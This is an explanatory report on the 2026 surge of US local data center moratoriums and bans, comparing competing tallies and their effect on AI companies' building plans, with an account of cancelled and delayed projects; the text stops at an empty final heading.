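# How the 2026 wave of local data center bans affects the building plans of large AI companies

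## What happened in summer 2026, and how does a data center get permission?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses servers and the equipment to power and cool them. AI companies train and run their models in data centers, the largest of which now draw as much electricity as a big city. In the United States, town and county governments have much of the say over where data centers can be built. In June and July 2026, hundreds of these governments refused new projects or put them on hold.

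On 10 August 2026, two news sites reported that the number of US data center bans had passed 500. In *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*, published by Tom's Hardware, Ben Stockton wrote that local politicians in both Republican and Democratic areas were turning away new data centers in growing numbers, and called this a threat to the expansion that AI firms need. Stan (2026) put the claim more strongly in The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*: "The scarce resource is no longer power contracts or chips. It is politics."

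Both articles drew on The Information's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*, a tally Shane Burke compiled from thousands of legal documents and local news stories. The tally included more than 500 active restrictions at the start of August, up from about 300 that the outlet had found by late June. More than 150 towns and counties acted in July alone, many in emergency meetings.

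Journalists published the total in August, but the towns and counties had voted earlier. June and July were the busiest months up to then. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, charted 173 new moratoriums (temporary stops) in June 2026, against 8 in June 2025. The headlines also use the word "bans" loosely. The Information counts temporary and permanent measures together, and most places have chosen temporary ones. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), only a few have proposed anything longer.

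A bigger problem with reading the tally as a threat to big tech is that it counts every place equally. A rural county that no builder has ever approached adds one to the total, and so does a county where an enormous campus is planned. Five hundred restrictions could therefore hold back a great deal of computing capacity or almost none. The effect depends on who builds data centers, what permissions they need, and at which point a local government can stop them.

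### Who builds data centers, and how large they are

The biggest customers for data centers are the hyperscalers, companies that run computing at the largest scale, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. They build some of their data centers and lease the rest from firms that specialize in finding land, arranging power and constructing buildings. The developer is the company that applies for permission, either a hyperscaler or a firm that plans to lease to one.

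Hyperscalers own about half of the 39 gigawatts of data center capacity running in North America, and tenants lease the other half, according to JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* (2025). Among projects under construction, the leased share is 60%, and hyperscalers are building the other 40% for their own use, according to the law firm Mintz (2026), citing JLL. TrendForce's *CSPs Reshape Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon has the most self-built sites and Oracle builds almost none. When a county board refuses a project, the applicant is therefore often a firm few residents have heard of, and the hyperscaler is affected only later, when it cannot lease the space.

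The industry measures a data center by the power it can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), and the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, so a one-gigawatt campus running at full capacity would use about a quarter more than San Diego. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW for computing hardware, not counting cooling. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin would reach more than twice that in 2028.

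### What residents object to

Most of the stated objections follow from that size. Residents expect their electricity bills to rise when a utility has to serve one huge new customer, and in dry regions they worry about the water that cooling can consume. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, which draws on interviews with local officials, utility staff and campaigners, lists bills, water and noise as the most consistent complaints. The cooling systems hum steadily, and the backup generators, which are often louder, add to the noise during tests. Residents also object to the loss of land, since a large campus can cover hundreds of acres, and to air pollution where the site burns gas or diesel.

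People also object to how the deals are made. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) reports anger over secret agreements, and recall campaigns against the officials who made them. In *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, Jackson and Bernard (2026) pass on advice from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, for recognizing a disguised data center application. The signs are a vague label such as "technology park", a shell company as applicant, a very large parcel, and heavy demand for power and water. Tax breaks are another grievance. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters chose to require a public vote before any data center developer gets a tax incentive. Several of the Federation's interviewees also noticed that, over the previous six to twelve months, complaints about particular sites had turned into opposition to data centers in general.

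### The chain of permissions

A large data center campus needs a series of permissions from local government, the state and an electric utility, and sometimes from federal agencies. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) is subtitled "No single agency approves a data center", which is also true well beyond Utah.

These times vary so much by place that any single figure is misleading. The local times in the table are for Maryland and come from Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). They are toward the slow end; an older checklist from the trade publication Data Center Knowledge allows three months for a rezoning and as little as ten days for a site plan. The air and water entries are for Utah. The grid figure, from the investment firm MMCG Invest, is the least reliable and is better read as an upper limit than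 as a typical wait.

| Permission | Who grants it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special permit | Elected council or county board, usually after a planning commission hearing | 12–24 months |
| Preliminary plan, site plan, engineering plans | Local planning board and staff | 12–18 months, then 6–9 months for each of the other two |
| Grading and building permits | Local building and fire officials | 2–3 months, then 1–2 months |
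| Air permit | State environmental agency | At least 30 days of public comment; about a year more if the state requires air monitoring first |
| Water supply and discharge | Local water utility, or the state if the site has its own source or outflow | 20-day protest period for water rights; at least 30 days of comment for individual discharge permits |
| Grid connection | Electric utility and regional grid operator; state utility commission for some contracts | Up to five years |

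In Maryland, the stages from rezoning to building permit would take about three to five and a half years if done one after another. Few developers would wait for one stage to finish before starting the next, and in Utah, local, state and utility reviews often run at the same time.

**Land and rezoning.** The developer first secures a site, often with an option to buy that it will use only if the approvals come through. It then checks the zoning code, the local law that divides land into districts and lists what anyone may build in each. If the code allows data centers there "by right", local staff check the plans against existing rules and no elected body votes. Otherwise, the developer must ask for a rezoning or a special permit, which requires public notice, a hearing and a vote. DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026) treats this second route as the usual one for large campuses. Residents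 have the most influence at this stage, and an approval may not be final. In Ohio, for example, opponents have two years to challenge a zoning approval on procedural grounds.

Not every local government has this power. States decide how much authority over land to give local governments, according to the National Association of Counties' *Informational Primer and County Considerations* (2026). Some states give very little. Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally cannot zone at all.

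Once the use is lawful, planners review the **site plan**, including drainage, traffic, fire access, landscaping, and distance from the neighbors. At this stage, a county can attach conditions that change a project without stopping it. NACo gives typical setbacks of 200 to 500 feet from homes, and noise limits of 65 decibels at the property line, or 55 in quieter areas.

**Grading and building permits** are mostly technical. Officials check the engineering drawings against building and fire codes, inspect the work during construction, and certify the finished building for use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a large AI site takes around two years to build.

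**Air and water.** Nearly every data center has backup generators, and a site with enough of them needs a state air permit. In Utah the threshold is five tons a year of any of the main regulated pollutants. A campus that generates its own electricity with gas turbines faces a more demanding review. Water is simpler for a site that connects to an existing public system, because the supplier already holds the rights. A developer that wants to drill its own wells or discharge into a river has to apply to the state, and building across streams or wetlands can also require a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers.

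Before a data center connects to the grid, the utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the load, and the developer signs a financial commitment to back its request. The town has no vote in this. Some developers avoid the wait for a connection by building on-site power. OpenAI did this at its Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where a gas plant let it bypass the interconnection queue, according to MMCG Invest. The turbines require a state air permit.

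### Moratorium, ban, denial and vested right

A moratorium is a temporary stop on accepting or approving applications. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of 222 moratoria on data centers, solar and wind farms, and battery storage, adds that the government must be using the time to study the problem and write new rules. Otherwise, a judge may find the moratorium arbitrary. The median length in the survey is 365 days, and Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* gives one year as a common legal maximum. But Ypsilanti, Michigan, began with 60 days, and Harvey County, Kansas, voted in January 2026 for a pause until the end of 2028.

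A moratorium's wording determines which steps it blocks. DeKalb County, Georgia, wrote a broad one in 2025 that barred officials from accepting, granting or denying rezonings, special permits, land disturbance permits, building permits, business licenses or certificates of occupancy. That covers the local process from the first hearing to the building's opening. Ypsilanti's moratorium stopped only the issuing of permits. Neither kind blocks the state's air permit or the utility's grid study, so a developer willing to spend the money can pursue those while it waits. States can intervene at steps that towns cannot. In the summer of 2026, New York paused environmental permits and the governor of Texas told agencies to hold approvals.

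A ban has no end date. It removes data centers from the uses that the local code allows, so a developer has nothing to apply for at the first step. On 2 June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, prohibited data centers throughout the city, with 86% in favor. Some bans cover only larger buildings. Groton, Connecticut, an example in AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, followed a one-year moratorium with a ban on data centers above 12,500 square feet. That limit allows a small server building but rules out anything a hyperscaler would want.

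A denial is the refusal of a single project, usually in a vote on rezoning or a special permit. It doesn't require a moratorium or ban. Argus Media reported that the city council of San Marcos, Texas, rejected a rezoning after hours of debate about water. Such decisions don't appear in a count of restrictive laws, but one denial can affect a company's plans more than a dozen moratoriums in counties where nobody had applied.

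Some local governments have ended by-right approval instead of passing a moratorium. Their zoning codes still permit data centers, but each one now needs a hearing and a vote. This is the usual approach in Virginia, where courts have held that localities have no general power to pass moratoriums. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, chose it for that reason. In July, Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) described Prince William County preparing a similar change. Venable also listed a moratorium that Front Royal and Warren County had adopted in June despite the court rulings.

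A developer may have a vested right against all of these. A vested right is legal protection from rules that a government adopts after a project has reached a certain stage of approval, which differs by state. According to the law firm Vorys, some states require only a complete permit application, while others require the permit itself. A third group requires an approval and substantial good-faith spending or work in reliance on it. Owning the land or having a place in the interconnection queue is not enough under any of these rules.

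In Chatham County, North Carolina, for example, the developer ECO TIP West had a county zoning permit confirming that its planned 750 MW data center was allowed by right. The company says it spent more than $11 million in reliance on the permit before the county passed a moratorium. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the company argues in the lawsuit that followed that the permit and the spending together gave it a vested right, which the later moratorium could not take away.

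## How many places restrict data centers, and do the counts agree?

The figure of 500 restrictions that made headlines in August 2026 came from one of many tallies. From August to October, news outlets, a law firm, an association of cities and several private trackers published totals ranging from 76 to nearly 700. The United States has no central register of local ordinances, so anyone who wants a total has to search thousands of council agendas and news stories and decide what to count.

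### The tallies side by side

The best-known series of counts starts with The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*, from late June. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that the list went back to 2023, but that the vast majority of the measures dated from 2026. According to Stan, a separate review by Heatmap, a climate news site, had found more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states by early August.

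Two lists are longer still. In *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, written for the rural news site The Daily Yonder, Tilton (2026) analyzed nearly 700 entries from the FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps oil, gas and data center development. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) lists 632 jurisdictions that had paused data centers, based on a search of agendas and minutes by GatherGov, a company that follows local government meetings.

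Other lists are much shorter. The newsletter Interconnected's dashboard, which its writer built with the AI model Claude, showed 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 in early August. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's overview, reports more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities, an association of city governments, found only 76 places that had adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban.

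The newest national figures are from October. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) appeared on 7 October. At the end of the month, Davis and Olson wrote of "more than 300 local moratoriums". Tom's Hardware uses the same figure in its headline, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

| Tally | Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
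|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 222 | Moratoriums on data centers, crypto mining, solar, wind and batteries, including proposed and expired ones |
| The Information, via Chang | Late June | Over 300 | Temporary and permanent measures since 2023 |
| Interconnected | Early August | 183 | Active moratoriums |
| The Information, via Stan | Early August | Over 500 | Places that ban or restrict data centers |
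| Heatmap, via Stan | Early August | Over 530 | Restrictive local laws |
| McGuireWoods | August | Over 100 | Local governments with bans or restrictions |
| National League of Cities, via Route Fifty | August | 76 | Places that adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban |
| FracTracker, via Tilton | August | Nearly 700 | Bans, moratoriums, zoning changes and other ordinances, 84% of them enacted |
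| Adhikari | 10 September | 632 | Places that paused data centers, according to meeting records |
| ABC 10 News San Diego | 7 October | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban |
| Davis and Olson | 31 October | Over 300 | Local moratoriums |

The totals in the last three rows differ because they come from different lists. The lower count on October 31 almost certainly doesn't mean that half the restrictions had ended since September. Most of the moratoriums were a few months old by then and typically run for about a year, so few can have lapsed.

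### Why the totals differ

In Bommarito's April edition, only 148 of the 222 moratoriums were in force. Another 24 were pending, and 50 had expired, been rescinded or been replaced. Interconnected leaves out inactive moratoriums, which is one reason its total is low.

**Zoning rules.** FracTracker's list includes bans and moratoriums, but also zoning updates and other protective ordinances, which can still allow data centers to be built. In September, the city council of North Little Rock, Arkansas, limited data center campuses to one class of industrial zone and required each to get a conditional permit and prove that it wouldn't strain the local power and water systems. The National League of Cities counts such rules separately and found at least 28 cities and counties that had passed them.

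Some counts include measures that are not law. About 16% of FracTracker's entries, roughly 110, were not yet law in August. The League's count of 76 also includes failed attempts. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counts at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans "passed or proposed" in California since June.

Counts of laws run higher than counts of places because one town can pass several laws. Monterey Park, California, adopted a 45-day pause before its voters approved a permanent ban, so it appears twice in a count of laws. Towns and counties also overlap. Front Royal, Virginia, is the seat of Warren County, and each adopted a moratorium in June, so they count as two jurisdictions.

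**Search effort** probably affects the counts as much as definitions do. Route Fifty notes that the League's tracker isn't exhaustive, and Georgia Tech separately counted almost 40 local governments with moratoriums in Georgia alone, which is about half of the League's national total.

Even lists with similar totals differ on when the measures passed. In early August, The Information had a little over 500 and Heatmap a little over 530. But Heatmap dated fewer than 190 of its laws after 1 June. The monthly series that Davis and Olson took from Bommarito's later data has 173 new moratoriums in June, and The Information has more than 150 in July. Together, those two months come to more than 320, far above Heatmap's figure for a slightly longer period. Either at least one of the three sources is wrong, or they cover different kinds of measures.

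Some of the summer increase may also come from better searching. The Information's total rose by about 200 between late June and early August, and July votes account for a little over 150 of that. The rest must be either votes from the days just before and after July or older measures that the outlet had missed in June.

Even so, local restrictions clearly surged in 2026. Davis and Olson's chart, which starts in January 2023, shows very few moratoriums in any month before 2026. Interconnected's narrower count more than tripled between April and August. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by 5 August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. About 500 is a reasonable figure for the number of places with a moratorium or ban in early October, though a stricter list might include little more than 300.

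### What the measures contain

*Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026), a weekly briefing from a firm that tracks local regulation, listed nine new moratoriums for 14–18 September. They ranged from 120 days in Woodburn, Oregon, to 18 months in Lima, Ohio. Lima plans to use the time to study siting, water capacity and electricity demand, and its moratorium exempts a Google facility already under construction.

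The others were mostly for six months or a year, but the circumstances varied. Manatee County, Florida, unanimously adopted a 12-month moratorium without public discussion, after neighboring DeSoto County had approved a controversial project. In McDonald, Ohio, the village council passed a one-year emergency moratorium the day after a developer, Oppidan, presented plans for eight to 12 data center buildings on the site of a former steel mill. The one-year moratorium in Marysville, Kansas, covers hyperscale, cloud, AI and cryptocurrency facilities but not ordinary server rooms, so a local hospital or bank could presumably still install its own servers.

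Larger places have acted too. Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously in June for a 150-day pause that exempts existing projects. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month pause that applies only to large-scale centers, according to S&P Global. On 27 July, Hillsboro, a technology hub outside Portland, became the first place in Oregon to approve a moratorium.

Permanent bans are much rarer. In August the National League of Cities knew of three: Monterey Park; Marshall County, Indiana; and St. Charles, Missouri. Its list leaves out partial bans such as Groton's. In the September week that Urbano covered, Woodford County voted unanimously to become the first county in Kentucky to permanently ban data center construction.

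Whether a moratorium acts as a pause or a ban depends on what the local government does during it. Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026) calls the temporary measures regulatory "time-outs". That description fits most of the ordinances, but some of the campaigns behind them want more than a pause. In Wiscasset, Maine, where new town officials put a 180-day moratorium on the November ballot, a cofounder of the local opposition group told The Daily Yonder that he hoped the town would use the time to draft something that "really restricts data centers".

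Many of the restrictions on Urbano's list stopped no current project. Officials in Alachua, Florida, in Woodburn, and in Foley, Alabama, said that no data center application was pending. The Alachua vote came from a planning and zoning commission, which in many places only advises the elected board, so a careful tally might not include it yet. In Statesville, North Carolina, as in Lima, the new moratorium exempted a project already underway. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that local and state governments across the country are increasingly writing restrictions before anyone has proposed a specific project.

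In other places, a proposed data center clearly prompted the vote. The Rockefeller Institute reported that more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, in May to oppose a planned 300 MW data center on 120 acres, and the board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium. Public opposition doesn't always lead to a moratorium, though. In September, the town board of Massena, also in New York, voted one down, which cleared the way for a 400 MW project. Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas, also rejected moratoriums.

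### Is the opposition bipartisan?

Much of the coverage, including the August article in Tom's Hardware, describes opposition to data centers as bipartisan, and the places described above fit that description. Montgomery County votes heavily Democratic, as does Seattle, which has also passed a moratorium, according to WilmerHale. Manatee County and the area around Marysville vote heavily Republican. Many of the local votes were unanimous, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because one party holds every seat on many local boards and others are officially nonpartisan.

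Politicians from both parties have backed statewide pauses on data centers. Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) reports that New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, and Arizona's Democratic attorney general, Kris Mayes, did so within weeks of each other. Ayotte was up for re-election, and Heatmap News suspects she was trying to avoid trouble in a bad year for Republicans. If so, that suggests she thinks voters favor a pause.

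At a White House event in August, President Donald Trump urged local officials to accept data centers and said that any mayor or governor who could get a large one should "absolutely want it". Republican commissioners who vote for a moratorium are going against a president of their own party.

According to Stan, who cites CNN, Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose data centers in their area. The blog Live in the Future reports 70% from a March Gallup survey, which may be the same poll. The blog also mentions a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which one in three Americans approved of the pace of data center construction.

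Gallup asked about a data center close to home, and people often object to a large building nearby that they would accept farther away. Reuters/Ipsos asked about the pace of construction, and those who didn't approve may include many with no strong view. Neither result shows that seven in ten Americans want fewer data centers overall.

Gallup's finding that 71% of American adults oppose a local data center implies that at least a large minority on each side of the party divide is opposed. Neither party has much more than half of adults, even with the independents who lean its way. If half the country leaned Democratic and all of those people were opposed, about 42% of everyone else would still have to be opposed for the total to reach 71%. The same holds with the parties reversed. The national total can't show whether one party is much more opposed than the other.

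The claim that opposition is bipartisan is right in the sense that a developer can't avoid it by building only where one party governs.

### Do the restrictions fall where companies plan to build?

Restrictions seem to be concentrated in the regions where the most data centers are being built. More than 400 of the 500 restrictions in The Information's count are in the Midwest and South, the two leading regions for new data centers, according to Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers*. But those regions also contain nearly four-fifths of all US counties, so restrictions passed at random could have produced much the same pattern.

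The July figures are harder to explain that way. Nearly three-quarters of that month's moratoriums were in southern states such as Georgia and Florida, though the South has fewer than half of the country's counties. The South also has nearly half of the planned data center construction, according to Tilton. Data centers and moratoriums overlap most clearly in Georgia, which ranks fourth among the states with 276 existing and planned data centers, and where Georgia Tech found almost 40 local moratoriums.

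Restrictions and planned construction match even less closely at the local level. Tilton found that only 25% of FracTracker's nearly 700 entries were in rural counties, while two-thirds of new facilities are planned for rural communities. If both figures are right, the places that attract most new projects have passed only about a quarter of the restrictions.

The comparison is rough. Tilton sorts the restrictions by county, using federal definitions that can place outlying counties with a lot of farmland in a metropolitan area, so a campus in a field an hour from Atlanta might be in a metropolitan county. Unless the two-thirds figure is based on the same definitions, the gap could be narrower than it appears. Neither number reflects the size of the projects.

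Still, there are good reasons to expect a gap between rural and metropolitan areas. Metropolitan areas have hosted data centers for decades, so their residents and officials know what one involves. The new AI campuses need far more land, power and water than the older cloud facilities did, which pushes developers into the countryside. Rural residents often have no local newspaper to report on a project, and developers may disclose little. In June, Tilton and a colleague found 129 Facebook groups fighting data centers in rural areas and 345 in metropolitan ones. Rural groups made up 27% of the total, close to the rural share of restrictions. That suggests rural areas have fewer restrictions mainly because fewer opponents have organized there so far, rather than because rural boards are less willing to listen.

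They may catch up. By August, FracTracker's list already had 151 enacted measures in rural areas of 34 states, and opposition groups nationwide had grown to 580, with more than 640,000 members. Tilton thinks it is too early to say how much such groups will change local policy.

State law creates another mismatch, between where data centers are concentrated and where local governments are free to restrict them. Virginia has the most existing and planned data centers of any state and Texas is second with 537, but both states limit what local governments can do to stop one. Davis and Olson's map of 720 sites, 539 of them planned and 181 under construction, has its densest clusters in Northern Virginia, Texas and Georgia. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice declined to impose a pause.

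## Which projects were cancelled, delayed or moved?

Three organizations count affected projects instead of restrictions. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Heatmap counts cancellations. Relae, a climate company called Carbon Direct until recently, published a list that includes stalled projects and has since published a quarterly count of cancellations.

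| Tracker | Period | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | Not given; at least 4.7 GW | Cancelled |
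| Heatmap | 2026, to early August | Over 50 | Not given | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | 2026, to early October | Not given | Over $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 | $170 billion | Blocked, withdrawn or stalled |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

### What the three tallies show

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes the first three months of the year as the worst quarter on record for developers, about equal in scale to all of 2025. Compared with the group's 2025 figures, as reported by Fortune (2026), the quarter had more affected projects but a somewhat lower total value. In the second quarter, the number of affected projects fell from 75 to 45 and their value fell by almost half, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

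That drop suggests that more moratoriums don't necessarily mean more lost projects. June alone brought 173 new moratoriums, yet the quarter that included June had 30 fewer disrupted projects than the one before. A moratorium passed in late June may take months to show up as a delayed project, which could explain some of the gap. Many of the summer's moratoriums were also passed in places where no project was pending.

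TechSpot adds that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Data Center Watch studies political risk, so it is more likely to notice a project once people start objecting to it, and its figures don't show that half of all new US data centers ran into trouble.

Most of the disruptions in Data Center Watch's count are probably delays. The group counted 75 blocked or delayed projects in the first quarter, while Fortune reports a little over 20 cancellations. The two numbers may come from different lists, but if both are about right, roughly seven in ten of the affected projects had not been cancelled. People who repeat the larger number often treat all the projects as cancelled. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells cooling systems, says more than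 75 projects have been "killed" so far in 2026, which looks like the same first-quarter total.

Heatmap's narrower count also rose, to 25 cancellations in 2025, about four times the 2024 number. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that these cancellations removed at least 4.7 GW from developers' plans, mostly in states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. None was in Texas. The average is about 190 MW per project, or somewhat more if Heatmap couldn't establish the size of every one. That is a big data center, but it has less than a fifth of the capacity of a one-gigawatt AI campus.

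The same survey found 770 planned data centers, at least 99 of which faced local opposition, according to Gizmodo. So about 3% of planned projects, and a quarter of the contested ones, were cancelled in 2025. Gizmodo notes that cancellations may have increased partly because more data centers were proposed. Heatmap's researchers answer that cancellations quadrupled while the electricity used by data centers grew by only about 22%. This is a weak reply, because electricity use depends on the data centers already running, and the number of new proposals may have grown much faster.

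By early August 2026, Heatmap had counted twice as many cancellations as in all of 2025. Stan also gives Heatmap's failure rates for contested proposals, which are 71% in Michigan and 56% in Indiana. These rates exclude projects that nobody fought, so a developer proposing a new project in Michigan does not face a 71% chance of failure. But in both states, opponents who organize against a project now win more often than they lose, which was far from true nationally in 2025.

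On 6 October, Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) concluded from a new survey of public records and financial information that local opposition had cost developers much more than previously thought.

Relae, then called Carbon Direct, released its first list on 1 July, covering 46 AI data center projects in 20 states (Carbon Direct, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of the blocked investment was in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2024. According to the newest figures, from *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026), community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. The article's summary puts the total for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, but this must be an error for $271 billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.

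Heatmap and Relae may not be independent. Carbon Direct gives six cancellations for 2024, 25 for 2025 and more than 20 for 2026 up to 15 May. Those add up to more than 51, but the company's own list has only 46 projects, including stalled ones. Its 2025 figure and the fourfold rise both match Heatmap's, so Carbon Direct probably took the yearly numbers from Heatmap. If it did, the two trackers' agreement about 2025 is not independent confirmation.

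The dollar figures need the most caution because they measure what developers had said they would spend, and developers had spent hardly any of that money when the projects stopped. Uptime Institute (2026), a data center advisory organization, reviewed projects that public protest had ended or put at high risk early in the year. It found that cancellations typically come while the developer is still acquiring land or seeking zoning and planning approval. In the cases it described, no one had invested in physical infrastructure yet. Even the $11 million that ECO TIP West says it spent in Chatham County is a tiny fraction of what a 750 MW campus costs to build.

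Some announced projects would never have gone ahead anyway. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models data center construction, accepts that projects are being delayed and cancelled but criticizes analyses that treat unfounded gigawatt-scale announcements as real. A speculative project can add billions of dollars to a total of blocked investment even if no company has agreed to use the building.

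Adding the totals together would make the count less accurate, because the trackers cover many of the same projects and a project listed as delayed in spring may be listed as cancelled in autumn. The average project is worth about $4 billion in Relae's third-quarter list and $1.5 billion in Data Center Watch's second-quarter list. The safest reading is that local opposition ended a few dozen projects in 2025 and at least twice as many in 2026, and delayed many more.

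### Denials stopped more projects than bans did

Relae's third-quarter count is the most useful of these for judging the bans because it separates projects by how they ended. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects, zoning bans stopped another four, and developers withdrew the remaining five.

Bans account for 25% of the third quarter's cancellations, although July alone brought more than 150 new local restrictions. Denials of individual projects account for nearly half. A larger share for denials is expected, because every denial affects an actual project and many bans do not.

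The true share for bans and moratoriums could be higher, because a project is counted as a withdrawal even if its developer withdrew in response to a one-year moratorium. If restrictions were behind all five withdrawals, they would account for nine of the 16 projects. But some developers withdraw because they expect a vote to deny their project. With only 16 projects, reclassifying two or three would change which category is largest.

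Cancellation counts also leave out delays, the most common effect of a moratorium. A project that waits a year and then gets its permit never appears in Relae's quarterly count, although Data Center Watch might list it as delayed. No tracker can count the projects that developers never proposed because a county had already barred data centers.

### Projects stopped or contested before June 2026

Several of the best-known cases came before the summer wave, so the June and July restrictions can't have caused them.

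**Microsoft in Caledonia, Wisconsin.** In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a planned data center in this village south of Milwaukee after residents objected. The company withdrew its request to rezone 244 acres and said it would look for another site in the area. This is the clearest example of a hyperscaler giving up a site under its own name.

In Saline, Michigan, a local vote went against a $16 billion data center intended for OpenAI and Oracle, but construction began within weeks, according to Fortune. Recording the vote as a cancellation would therefore have been a mistake.

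**Apex, North Carolina.** Natelli Investments planned a 250 MW campus in Wake County, with six buildings about 70 feet tall on roughly 190 acres. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that early in 2026 the firm withdrew its applications to rezone the land and have the town annex it. Residents had protested about water, air quality and costs, but Natelli cited changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction.

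Iceotope's writer, who lives in nearby Raleigh, describes what appears to be the same project but attributes the withdrawal more to the moratorium. In that account, the Apex council unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium and the developer withdrew. The site was a few miles from a nuclear plant and its cooling reservoir, so power and water were both close. Natelli formally withdrew, but the town had just made its project much harder to build, so the case could be classified as either a voluntary withdrawal or a result of the moratorium.

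**Stratos**, in Box Elder County, Utah, is the largest of the contested projects. It would cost $100 billion and cover 40,000 acres, nearly three times the area of Manhattan. Its backers are the investor Kevin O'Leary and Utah's Military Installation Development Authority. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), an opinion piece by a former Trump White House official, describes a plan to generate all the power on site from a gas pipeline that crosses the property, without connecting to the local grid. The water would come from farm irrigation rights already attached to the land, and the developers say the campus would use less water than the farming it replaces.

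More than 3,700 people filed protests over the Stratos project with the state's Division of Water Rights. The county commission approved the project at a heated meeting where one commissioner told the crowd to "grow up". As of early June, Stratos had not been cancelled, but opponents were trying to force a referendum to reverse the county's approval.

The six-month moratorium in Lysander, New York, also belongs to this earlier period. The town board passed it in May, so it was due to end in November unless the board extended it.

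### Projects affected from June 2026 onward

**Google in Hermantown, Minnesota.** Google has proposed a $2 billion hyperscale data center in Hermantown. In response, the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium on 16 June, according to Data Center Watch. The moratorium adds one to the national count, but it doesn't affect Google's plans because Superior has no authority over land in Hermantown.

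On 30 July, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek ordered the cancellation of a land sale for a data center in Salem, according to Iceotope. The developer lost its site because of the governor's order, not a local ban or a denial, so a tally of local restrictions would not include this case.

**North Tonawanda, New York.** In June the city council unanimously extended a moratorium that blocks the conversion of an 80,000-square-foot cryptocurrency facility to AI computing. The plans included closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water and so needs much less of it. Residents complained mainly about noise, and the city has cited an operator already on the site for exceeding noise limits.

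**Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota.** A moratorium also stopped a proposed 54,000-square-foot data center, again designed with closed-loop cooling. Iceotope lists the moratorium among the year's restrictions but doesn't date it. Both buildings are small compared with the campuses that hyperscalers want, so losing them hardly affects the supply of AI computing, though it matters to their developers.

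**McDonald, Ohio.** Oppidan's plan for the former steel mill site is potentially much larger, but the village put it on hold for a year with an emergency moratorium in September. This is the most direct case of a moratorium interrupting an active proposal, though the project has not been cancelled so far.

On 9 June, Seattle's city council voted unanimously to freeze new large data centers, after receiving more than 98,000 emails from the public. This case is harder to classify because Iceotope names no developer that had to abandon a project as a result.

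Hermantown is the only one of these later cases in which a hyperscaler has been named, and the project there has not stopped. This is weak evidence that the bans spared hyperscalers, because many applicants plan to lease to one but may not have a tenant yet at the zoning stage, or may be keeping the tenant's name secret.

### Did blocked projects move elsewhere?

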